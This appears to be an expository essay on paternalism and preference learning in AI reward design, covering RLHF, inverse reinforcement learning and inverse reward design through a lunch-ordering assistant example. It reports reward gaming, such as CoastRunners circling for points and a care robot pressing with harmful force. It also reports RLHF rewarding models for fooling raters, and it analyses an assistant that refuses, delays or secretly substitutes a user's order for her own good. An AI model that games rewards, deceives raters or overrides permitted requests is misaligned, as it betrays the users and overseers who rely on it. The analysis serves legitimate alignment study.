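# Paternalism and Preference Satisfaction in Objectives Learned from Human Feedback

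## What a learned objective is and what counts as paternalism

An AI system has a learned objective when it infers its goal from what people choose, rate, rank or write, instead of having its designers specify it. Today's language-model assistants get part of their training this way. People's choices are imperfect evidence of what is good for them, so designers must decide, as doctors, parents and legislators have long had to, whether to give people what they ask for or what would be good for them. Philosophers use the term paternalism for overriding someone's choice for their own benefit.

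Suppose a software assistant orders lunch every working day for one person, the diner. She usually asks for salad, but today she asks for chocolate cake. The assistant has months of her past orders, a note in which she once wrote that she wants to eat better, and the café's menu, which lists ingredients. It can order the cake or do something else.

### Reward functions and policies

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or course of action, and the system tries to make that number as large as possible. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, the best policy has the largest expected total R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … over the whole sequence of situations. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the system looks for that policy by trial and error.

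If the assistant earns one point whenever the meal that arrives matches the order, its best policy today is to send cake. If it instead earns one point for every salad it delivers, its best policy is to send salad whatever the diner types. The learning method is the same in both cases, so the difference in what she gets for lunch comes entirely from the reward.

Writing a good reward by hand is harder than it looks. If the assistant earns one point per completed order, it can raise its score by splitting one lunch into twenty single-item orders. If it loses a point for every hundred calories, it scores highest by ordering nothing. These rules are proxy rewards, meaning the rewards the designer wrote down rather than the ones she intended. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the example of CoastRunners, a racing game in which an AI agent trained to maximise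 its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Better methods of writing reward functions have not solved the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write the reward functions and revise them based on the results. These rewards typically far outperform the ones people write. Even so, a simulated care robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with over three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On a humanoid-robot benchmark, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper. The evidence is enough to show that such failures happen, but it is a weak guide to how often.

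Designers often have the system infer the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a written reward tends to fit only the situations its designer had in mind. For language models, there may be no obvious formula to write. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and the system learns a reward from the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is one kind of reward learning, which is any method that infers a reward function from human behaviour, comparisons, orders or instructions.

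Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because many different ones fit the same behaviour, a problem that Gabriel takes from earlier work by Ng and Russell. Someone who eats salad for months might love it, be on a diet, or be choosing the cheapest thing on the menu, and these three people would feel quite differently about getting cake. Gabriel adds that what people do or already believe cannot by itself settle what ought to happen, because people can be mistaken. More data would not remove this more basic problem, so someone still has to decide what the learned number is supposed to measure.

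### Four senses of "what a person wants"

The obvious answer is that the number should measure what the diner wants, but that phrase covers at least four things.

Her choices are what she actually does. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. Her revealed preference depends on which choices we count, since she chose cake today but her record shows a preference for salad.

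The diner's stated wishes are what she says she wants, in the sense she plainly means. If she said "get me the chocolate cake" and an assistant brought a three-tier wedding cake, it would have followed her words without doing what she wished. Stated wishes are easy to confuse with choices because an order is both. But her old note about eating better is a stated wish even if none of her choices ever matched it.

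Her informed preferences are what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. Nobody can observe these directly. Gabriel notes that a system designed to satisfy them has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes, and that people with full information could still have harmful ends. For example, the diner might know all about sugar and still want the cake.

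A person's considered life plan is the set of goals and values that make up their idea of a good life. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) represents it as a function v, separate from u, which represents any other preference the person might act on, such as a passing craving. In this account, choosing by u is usually harmless when the choice is trivial, such as eating one slice of cake. But when the choice is momentous, such as eating cake for a year after a diabetes diagnosis, choosing by a u that departs from v is a breakdown of the person's agency.

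London and Heidari also define v as a list of scores, one for each of the person's goals, rather than a single number. One option beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose the diner cares about her health and about eating with her colleagues, and that salad at her desk scores (3, 1) while cake at a colleague's birthday scores (1, 3). Neither option beats the other. But a reward function must give each option a single number, so a system that ranks the two uses an exchange rate between health and company that she may never have set.

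The table lists four possible explanations for today's order. In all four, the diner chose cake, said today that they wanted it, and wrote in the old note that they wanted to eat better.

| What lies behind the order | Informed preference | Considered life plan |
|---|---|---|
| The cake contains hazelnuts. She is allergic and has not noticed. | Not this cake | Not this cake |
| She is tired, knows it breaks her diet, and on reflection still wants it today. | Cake | Salad |
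| It is a colleague's birthday. | Cake | Cake for company, salad for health |
| She has thought about it and given up dieting for good. | Cake | Cake |

The assistant sees the same evidence in every row. The menu lists the hazelnuts, but the assistant may have no record of the diner's allergy. In the last row, the months of salad and the old note are out of date, and an assistant that trusted them over today's order would be holding her to a plan she has dropped.

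### What counts as paternalism

On the usual analysis, paternalism is interference with a person's choice or judgement, against or without regard to their will, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* requires that the interferer act only because they believe that doing so will improve the person's welfare or in some way promote their interests, values or good. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, reads interference broadly, so that it includes manipulation and tampering with the information a person gets. He also lets indifference to a person's values count alongside opposition to them. Indifference matters for software because a designer can easily build an assistant that maximises a health score without modelling the diner's wishes.

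All three parts are necessary. If the café has run out of cake, the diner goes without, but nobody has acted for her good. If the assistant steers her towards salad because a salad chain pays its maker a commission, she has grounds for complaint, but the steering isn't paternalistic. And if she asked the assistant last month to block desserts, she consented to the block, although today's order may withdraw that consent.

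The motive is the hardest part of paternalism to apply to a learned system, because a program may have no beliefs about anyone's good. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, offers some help by comparing paternalism to cruelty, which we define by the attitude behind it even though people can be cruel unintentionally or out of ignorance. In a learned system, the attitude could belong to the designers who added a health term to the reward, or to the raters who marked down replies that went along with the cake.

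Cholbi also argues that the wrong in paternalism lies less in closing off options than in substituting one's own judgement for another person's. On this view, honest persuasion isn't paternalistic, because it leaves the judgement with the other person, but even an offer can be. A voucher for choosing salad takes no options away from the diner, but Cholbi would consider it paternalistic if the assistant's maker offered it because she seems bad at deciding what to eat.

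Philosophers classify paternalism in two ways that are relevant to the cake example. Soft paternalism deals with choices that are not informed or not voluntary. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge when there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage and let him go on if he does. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft view as allowing interference only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. Hard paternalism allows interference, at least sometimes, even with an informed and voluntary choice.

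The other division is between means paternalism, which corrects how a person pursues her own goals, and ends paternalism, which replaces those goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these weak and strong paternalism. In its examples, requiring a seat belt corrects the means of someone who prefers safety to convenience, while requiring a helmet overrules the end of a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in his hair.

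The two divisions classify cases differently. Stopping the diner from eating the hazelnut cake is soft paternalism about means, since she wants to stay well and does not know that the cake would make her ill. In a similar case from London and Heidari, someone absorbed in conversation boards a downtown train when he wants to go uptown, and his friend drags him off it. Stopping the tired diner from eating cake that she knows breaks her diet is hard paternalism, but it concerns means as long as the diet is still her goal. Stopping the diner who has given up dieting is hard paternalism about ends.

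It is not always clear whose ends are at stake. Ben-Moshe describes a rider, paralysed from the neck down a few days earlier, who has full decisional capacity and asks doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years before the accident, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. A doctor who keeps him alive overrules his present ends in favour of his earlier ones. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism because the standard comes from the patient's own values. He contrasts it with the case of a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because of what society thinks about religion. He holds that internal paternalism is easier to justify, but grants that nobody can be certain that past judgements show what a person truly values. An assistant that quotes the diner's old note to her is in a similar position, though far less is at stake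 and the evidence is usually weaker.

### Five responses to the cake order

| Response | What the assistant does | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Orders the cake | No |
| Warn | Mentions the hazelnuts, then does as she says | No, on the three-part definition |
| Delay | Holds the order for ten minutes, unasked | Yes: soft if it is checking that she knows, hard if it is waiting out a craving she knows about |
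| Substitute | Sends salad | Yes, and deceptive if it hides the switch |
| Refuse | Openly declines to order cake, for her own good | Yes, on most readings |

Some writers would also count the warning as paternalism. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call nudges "libertarian paternalism". Nudges present options in ways that change what people tend to pick, without forbidding anything or changing incentives much, and Sunstein counts warnings among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a warning label interferes with nobody's liberty or autonomy, and that "benevolence" would describe such a policy just as well. A menu that always lists salad first is harder to classify, because it leaves every option open but relies on people's habit of picking whatever comes first instead of giving them a reason to eat salad.

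Substitution is the worst of the five if the assistant conceals it. Telling the diner that the cake has sold out would make cake harder for her to get and hide the interference from her. Refusal is open, and she can still walk to the café herself. But she has a claim on the assistant's help that she would not have on a stranger's, because ordering what she asks for is its job. This is a reply to the objection that refusal merely withholds help and doesn't interfere. Cholbi would probably count refusal as paternalistic in any case, since he holds that omissions can be paternalistic and the assistant is again acting on its own judgment about her lunch.

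### Three theories of well-being

Acting for someone's good requires some view of what is good for them. Philosophers usually sort such views into three families, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Hedonism holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so the cake is good for the diner to the extent that she enjoys it and does not suffer for it later. Desire theories hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants, but they differ over whether to count present desires, desires about one's life as a whole, or the desires one would have if informed. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. If health is on the list, it counts in favour of the salad even if she hates eating it.

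Informed desire does not easily justify giving people something other than what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a desire theory has to require desires the person actually has. If the diner would want salad were she better informed, but does not want it now, sending her salad satisfies none of her desires. Anyone who says the salad benefits her anyway is relying on an objective list theory instead.

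In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Tomašev, Ktena, Manzini and colleagues (2024) apply the same three families to the design of AI assistants. The volume warns developers against attending to user preferences alone, because what a user prefers may differ from what is good for her. But choosing a theory of well-being would not settle what the assistant may do, since one can consistently believe that salad is objectively better for a diner and that nobody may interfere with her choice of lunch.

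The assistant's designer therefore faces a dilemma. An assistant that only satisfies preferences will act on people's mistakes as well as their wishes, and will eventually order the hazelnut cake. An assistant that corrects mistakes needs a standard for what the diner should have ordered, and a licence, meaning a reason why it may act on that standard when she has asked for something else. A nutritionist at the next table might know that the salad is better for her and still have no licence to cancel her order.

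## The case for satisfying the preferences people reveal

One way out of the designer's dilemma is to say that the assistant should bring about whatever the diner's choices show she prefers, and that her preference is reason enough to act. Economists have built on this idea since the 1930s. Its best-known defender in AI is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a 2020 interview with Russell, the careers charity 80,000 Hours summarised his book *Human Compatible* in three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

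The first argument for satisfying revealed preferences is that people know more about their own lives than an assistant does. Today's cake order might come from a birthday, a craving or a decision to stop dieting, and only the diner knows which. The hazelnuts are an exception because the assistant knows about them and she doesn't, but it can warn her without overruling her choice.

Choices also leave a record that other people can check. If the assistant's maker says that the diner prefers salad, an auditor can count her orders in the log. There is no such record of what she would want if fully informed, so a maker who takes commission from a salad chain could claim that she would want salad to justify recommending it. Gabriel, who ultimately rejects the view, grants that choice data are accessible to a system, that welfare economists have studied them closely, and that they help a system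 respond to people as situations arise.

Finally, a system that serves preferences doesn't need a standard for what makes a lunch good. A designer who builds in a health target decides for every user how much pleasure or company to give up for better health. Users disagree about that tradeoff, and a system that gives each user what she prefers lets her make it her own way.

On a strict reading of the economic theory, a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, whereas Russell treats choices as evidence of an underlying preference. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* sets out a version of the problem in which a person has preferences about the future and acts "(roughly)" in accordance with them, which leaves room for mistakes.

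### Revealed preference theory

Revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, is used to test whether a person's choices could have come from one stable ranking. Its basic consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, says that, leaving ties aside, someone who picks x when y is on offer must never pick y when x is on offer.

Suppose that on Monday the café offers salad, soup and cake, and the diner picks salad. On Tuesday the cake has run out, and she picks soup over salad. This breaks the condition, because she chose salad on Monday when soup was available. No single ranking produces both choices. If she had picked salad again on Tuesday, and then soup over cake on a day without salad, all three choices would fit the ranking salad, soup, cake. The assistant could then predict her order from any menu of those three dishes. Her choices would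 still not show how much she prefers one dish to another, since rewards of 3, 2 and 1 fit them as well as 100, 5 and 1.

The condition tests only consistency. Someone who orders hazelnut cake every day passes it, even if they are allergic to hazelnuts. A sensible person can also fail it, as the economist Amartya Sen showed with examples of politeness. A guest who never takes the largest slice will choose the small one from a plate of small and medium slices, but the medium one once somebody adds a large slice. She fails the condition because she picked small over medium from the first plate and medium over small from the second. She follows a clear rule, but an observer can see it only by describing the options as "largest" and "not largest", which requires guessing her reason.

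The diner's choices also fail the condition, since she has chosen salad for months and cake today from the same menu. An economist might reply that her tastes changed, or that a birthday lunch is different from an ordinary one. AI researchers have mostly allowed for errors in people's choices instead.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, on an assumption about how well the person pursues their goals. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the standard definition in 2000, and early algorithms assumed that people act optimally. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount, researchers in 2007 and 2008 replaced this assumption with a noisily rational chooser, who picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

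P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / [exp(βV(a)) + exp(βV(b)) + …]

V(a) is the value of option a to the person, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available options. β sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best one.

To use the formula, the assistant calculates how well each of several candidate reward functions predicts the diner's choices. Suppose there are two candidates. If she cares about health, salad is worth 1 and cake 0. If she has a sweet tooth, cake is worth 1 and salad 0. With β = 1, a health-minded diner picks salad with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and a sweet-toothed one picks it 27% of the time. Each salad she orders therefore multiplies the odds that she is health-minded by 73/27, or about 2.7, and each cake divides them by the same amount. If the assistant began with even odds,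 then after five salads and one cake it puts the odds at about 55 to 1. The one cake, which was inconsistent with a simple ranking, now counts only as weak evidence that she has a sweet tooth.

Under a third candidate reward function, the diner picks whatever is cheapest. If salad is the cheapest dish, this function also gives salad 1 and cake 0. It predicts each of her lunches exactly as well as the health hypothesis does, so the odds between the two will not change until the assistant observes a lunch on a day when salad costs more than cake. The formula also gives the same probabilities for a careful person with weak preferences as for a careless one with strong preferences, because doubling V and halving β cancel out.

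Russell's answer is to use many kinds of evidence. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes watching someone withdraw money from a cash machine, step back and do it again. An observer might suspect an attempt to get round the withdrawal limit, until they notice a camera crew and realise the person is acting in a film. Russell suggests that a machine could form a general idea of human preferences from books, including novels, and then refine it for each individual. This helps where the right evidence exists, but Gabriel points out that choices are informative only about situations people actually meet, which leaves out many emergencies. A fixed rate of random error also describes addiction and habit poorly, and no value of β solves the harder problem of separating such mistakes from unusual preferences.

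### Learning from comparisons

Observing people is slow, and for many tasks there is no behaviour to observe. In RLHF, people compare two outputs instead. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) credits Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the approach in 2017 with work on games and other simulated tasks.

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the noisily rational chooser with two options and β set to 1. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

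P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer A. This result is most probable when the formula gives 0.7, so training fits the rewards to produce that value. Then exp(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7/0.3, and the gap between the rewards is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 90% majority a gap of about 2.2. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 10.85 and 10.

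The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the two gaps add up to 1.69, and about 84% should prefer A to C. In practice the reward model is a neural network fitted to many comparisons at once, so it can score answers that no rater has seen.

The figure of 0.85 does not show why the raters preferred A. Suppose someone has asked what to have for lunch, and A recommends salad. The raters may have liked A because it was accurate, because it was short, because they eat salad themselves, or because it flattered the person asking. Any of these reasons would produce the same gap. The figure also does not show whether the 30 raters who chose B really preferred it. All 100 raters may mildly prefer A, with 30 choosing B by mistake, or 70 may firmly prefer A while 30 firmly prefer B. In the second case, a model that always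 gives A will disappoint three people in ten.

A preference for something as a means can also be mistaken for a preference for it as an end. Van Roy notes that a choice between two dishes may depend on their effects on future health, so someone who picks salad may care only about what salad leads to. Christiano's team ran into this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. After training on raters' comparisons of short clips of play, the system climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy's explanation is that the raters had favoured clips that made progress towards the key, and the system had learned that being at the top of the ladder was good in itself.

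Small errors of this sort can be enough to keep an agent from its goal. In an example of Van Roy's, an agent has to pass through a halfway point that carries a penalty to win a large prize, and each new attempt takes a long time. If the learned reward credits the halfway point with a twentieth of the prize, the agent maximizes that reward by waiting there forever. Henrik Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a different formula, which scores each clip by the rewards in it plus the estimated value of the position where it ends. This helps to separate means from ends, but the learned reward can still confuse accuracy with flattery.

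### Whose preferences the raters supply

The argument that people know their own lives best applies when a diner chooses her own lunch. In RLHF, however, the person comparing two replies is usually not the user those replies are meant to help. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that their procedure aligned GPT-3, an early language model, to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

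Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, quote that passage as an unusual admission of how little such data represent. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, while 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow. The first figure partly reflects how they chose the papers, since they started with four well-known works on learning from feedback and collected others that cited them. That selection does less to explain the second figure, because researchers who rely on preferences have more reason to specify whose they are.

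Suppose most raters think a good assistant should talk people out of dessert. An assistant trained on their comparisons will try to talk a diner out of her cake. It will fully satisfy the preferences it learned, but those are other people's views about what she should eat. The designers added no health target and may believe their system is neutral.

Current training methods differ from the early ones but have not removed this problem, and none of those described here needs data from the diner. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant method for general assistants as pretraining, then fine-tuning on examples, then RLHF or one of its variants. One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, but as Smart and colleagues point out, it still depends on preference data. Other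 developers have a model do the rating. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write principles and a model judges outputs against them. Developers also train on tasks that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

A defender of preference satisfaction can answer that this is a fault in the data. Raters could supply a first guess about what people like, much as books do in Russell's proposal, and the assistant would then correct it from the diner's own orders and replies. This is a good answer for a system that keeps learning about its user after training, but it doesn't cover a reward model that a developer fits once and then freezes.

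### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues designed a framework for a system that keeps learning. They saw two flaws in plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watched a person get their morning coffee and copied their reward function would try to get coffee for itself, so the framework instead gives the robot the fixed aim of maximising the person's reward. Second, the standard method assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible while the robot watches. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would behave differently, for instance by showing it where the spare coffee is.

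Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models a human and a robot as players in a game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates after every move.

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies, and each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she will make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with every value of θ equally likely would infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot treats this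 as a sign that she is nearly indifferent, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

An observer who took her one paperclip and one staple at face value would get her preferences slightly wrong, because on her own she would have made two staples. Once people know that a system is learning from them, their choices are partly meant to teach it. The diner might order soup now and then to stop the assistant from settling on salad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as you would alone is not always the best way to teach such a robot, so designers should expect users to act differently. That complicates the claim that choices are evidence anyone can check, since an auditor reading the order log would need to know what the diner was trying to teach.

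Uncertainty also gives the system a reason to ask. Suppose the right lunch is worth 10 to the diner, the wrong one is worth nothing, and the irritation of being asked a question subtracts 0.5. If the assistant is 90% sure that she wants cake, sending it is worth 9 on average and asking first is worth 9.5, so it asks. Once it is more than 95% sure, it sends the cake without asking. Van Roy makes the same point about King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that knew it might have misunderstood could have asked whether he meant to include food.

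For years the method worked only on small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human act rationally. Laidlaw and colleagues, who use the later name "assistance games", then applied the approach to house-building in a version of Minecraft where the player can see a plan of the house and the assistant cannot. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. In simulation, a model of a human player completed 71% of the house with about 200 building actions when working alone, and 80% with 158 actions when helped by the assistant. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case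 the assistant built a wall too high, saw the player knock out a block, and removed the rest of the extra layer.

These are strong results for learning a goal that the user already has. The players had the plan in front of them, so they could not be wrong about what they were trying to build, but the diner may have no such plan. In the basic version of the game, the human knows θ by definition, so the claim that people know their own interests best is an assumption of the mathematics, which the results do not test. If the diner has not noticed the hazelnuts and an assistant asks whether she is sure about the cake, she will say yes.

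Laidlaw and colleagues propose assistance games as a possible replacement for RLHF in language models. They argue that RLHF rewards a model for fooling its raters and discourages it from asking questions, since raters usually score one reply at a time. Russell still favors machines that stay uncertain about what people want. In an October 2026 interview, reported in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that building machines that know exactly what people want is an unattainable goal, and that he regretted introducing the term "alignment" because it suggests that goal.

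### Gabriel's three problems

Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences have any authority over what a system should do. He argues that satisfying them is at best a weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy, and he gives three reasons.

People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They may be addicted, want to hurt themselves, or not know the consequences. They may also discount hyperbolically, giving a reward steeply more weight as it gets close. Suppose cake is worth 5 to a diner when she eats it, salad is worth 9 in how she feels a day later, and she divides each value by one plus the number of days she has to wait. On Monday, she values cake for Wednesday's lunch at 5/3 (about 1.7) and salad at 9/4 (2.25). At lunchtime on Wednesday, the cake is worth 5 and the salad 4.5. She would order salad in advance but cake on the day, so the two orders would reveal opposite preferences.

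Defenders of the view, whom critics call preferentists, can reply that the assistant should look at the whole record, in which the salads far outnumber the cakes. But once the assistant gives her advance orders more weight than today's, it is using a rule about which of her preferences count, a rule that it did not learn from her choices. Preferentists can also reply that if she knows about the harm and still wants the cake, respecting her requires giving it to her. This reply is consistent, and many people will accept it for cake, though fewer will accept it for heroin.

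Russell's treatment of autonomy has the same difficulty. When asked whether helpful machines would leave people dependent, he replied that people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help. It might tell someone to tie their own shoelaces, as parents eventually tell a child. This is at most paternalism about means if the person really prefers to stay independent and has shown it. But if the designer has merely assumed that preference, the machine is enforcing an ideal of self-reliance, and an opponent of paternalism would object to the comparison with parents.

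Gabriel's second problem is that people have preferences about how others live, and some of these are malicious. Counting the victims' preferences too may not protect them. If ten colleagues each have a mild preference, worth 1, that the diner not eat cake at her desk, and her own wish for it is worth 6, the total is 10 to 6 against her. John Harsanyi, an economist who based ethics on preference satisfaction, responded by excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. This is probably right, but it supports Gabriel's point, because the exclusion rests on a moral standard that nobody's choices revealed.

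The third problem is that preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone brought up in comfort. A diner who grew up with very little money might order the cheapest soup every day even though her employer pays for lunch. An assistant that learned from her orders would keep ordering the soup for her.

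A preferentist can recommend that the assistant offer the diner other dishes and see what she chooses, which a system unsure of her tastes has some reason to do anyway. If she loves the salmon, her choices will correct the system's estimate of her tastes. But her tastes may have changed in the process, and a system that can change tastes can also change them for the worse. Russell argues that video recommenders rewarded for viewing time learned to push users towards more extreme opinions because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. How much of this has happened is uncertain, but the incentive exists, because a system rewarded for satisfying preferences can do well by making them easier to satisfy. The preferentist therefore needs a way to distinguish coming to love salmon from being pushed towards extreme opinions. The diner's choices cannot provide one, since after either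 kind of change she would choose what she had come to like.

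## Inverse reward design: reading a stated objective as evidence

The assistant can learn about its goal from the reward its designer wrote, as well as from the diner's choices. That reward might be a point for every lunch that matches the order. A designer has usually checked that her reward works in the situations she foresaw, but written rewards go wrong in situations their designers did not foresee. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this difference to develop inverse reward design. In their method, the system treats the written reward, called the proxy, as evidence of the true reward, which is the one the designer intended. It works out which true rewards would have led her to write that proxy for the situations she foresaw.

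People interpret each other's words in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

In the paper's running example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not penalise, and drives into it. Alice would have written the same reward whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, because the robot would have behaved the same way on her maps. So her reward is no evidence of what she thinks about lava, though it is good evidence of what she thinks about grass.

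### From a written reward to probabilities

The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces behaviour in the training environment that is good by the true reward. To put this into an equation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each path by its features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells. A reward is a list of weights, one per feature, and a path's score is the sum of its features times their weights. Let w be the true weights and q the weights the designer wrote. Let F(q) be the average features of the paths that a robot maximising q takes in the training environment. Then w·F(q) measures how well that robot does by the true reward, and the likelihood of the proxy is

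P(q | w) = exp(β w·F(q)) / Z(w)

Z(w), the normalising constant, adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. This is the noisily rational chooser again, except that the person now chooses a reward function instead of a lunch, and β measures how competent she is at it. If P(w) is the probability of w before the system sees the proxy, the probability afterwards is

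P(w | q) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·F(q)) / Z(w)

Suppose the training map has a 5-step route that crosses two grass cells and a 7-step route entirely on dirt. Every step has a reward of −1. Alice either dislikes grass, in which case each grass cell adds a further −2, or doesn't care about it. She can write either reward for the robot. She writes the one that penalises grass, and the robot takes the dirt route. That route scores −7 whichever reward is true, so the exponential alone cannot distinguish the two hypotheses.

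The normalising constant separates the two possibilities because it includes the score the robot would have got if she had written the other reward. Under that reward the robot would have crossed the grass, scoring −9 if she dislikes grass and −5 if she doesn't. With β = 1, she writes the grass penalty 88% of the time if she dislikes grass and 12% of the time if she doesn't, so observing the penalty multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by about 7.4. With β = 2 the factor is about 55, and with β = 0 the odds don't change.

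The training map contains no lava, so each route on it gets the same score whether the true lava weight is 0 or −10. Both weights fit Alice's reward equally well, so reading it doesn't change the probability the robot assigns to either.

If the designer deliberately gave lava a reward of −10 but never tested on a map with lava, the method still ignores that number. The equation uses a written reward only through the behaviour it produces in training, so it discards explicit statements about situations that she foresaw but did not test.

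Z(w) is hard to compute, because a designer could have written infinitely many rewards and each one requires working out what a robot would do with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws N proxies at random and adds the candidate w itself:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·F(w)) + exp(β w·F(q₁)) + … + exp(β w·F(q_N))

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests why including w helps. The largest term in a sum of exponentials is often close to the whole sum, and no proxy does better by w than w does. The other approximation adds up over paths instead of proxies. If φ(ξ) stands for the features of a path ξ, then

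Z(w) ≈ [Σ exp(w·φ(ξ))]^β

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning from β demonstrations of the behaviour the proxy produces in training. Assuming a more competent designer has the same effect as observing more demonstrations.

### Why the robot also needs caution

Now the robot has to cross a new map. One route takes 5 steps and crosses a single lava cell, and the other takes 9 steps and avoids lava. The longer route scores −9. The shorter route scores −5 if lava is harmless and −15 if it carries a penalty of 10. At a 30% chance of the penalty, the shorter route's expected score is 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−15) = −8. A planner that maximises expected reward therefore crosses the lava, and would do so until the chance rose above 40%. A planner that compares worst cases takes the longer route, because −9 is better than −15.

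The robot stays off the lava because it infers that Alice's reward is no guide to lava and, by a separate decision, plans for the worst. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that maximising expected reward would in practice do little more than follow the proxy literally. As far as the robot can tell, the strange terrain might as easily be a magic carpet that carries it to the target. He argued for caution because designers know some surprises are catastrophic, and planning for the worst is a simple way to use this knowledge without spelling it out in the prior. Such caution is sensible for a robot near lava, but Alice's reward provides no evidence for it.

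Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, and changing that point can change the decision even when the assistant's information stays the same. Suppose an assistant cannot tell whether cake is worth 2 more to the diner than salad or 3 less. If it scores both dishes relative to salad, the worst case for cake is −3 and salad always scores 0, so it sends salad. If it scores them relative to cake, the worst case for salad is −2 and cake always scores 0, so it sends cake.

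Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for reward. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is if the starting position counts as zero, and tries to reproduce what it would have done in training if the average features from training count as zero. The third reference point adjusts for how much reward the map offers overall. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that a designer who wants a system to act differently when it doesn't know what to do has to specify that behavior. For a lunch assistant, this default determines whether it complies or intervenes when it is unsure what the diner would want.

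### The Lavaland experiment

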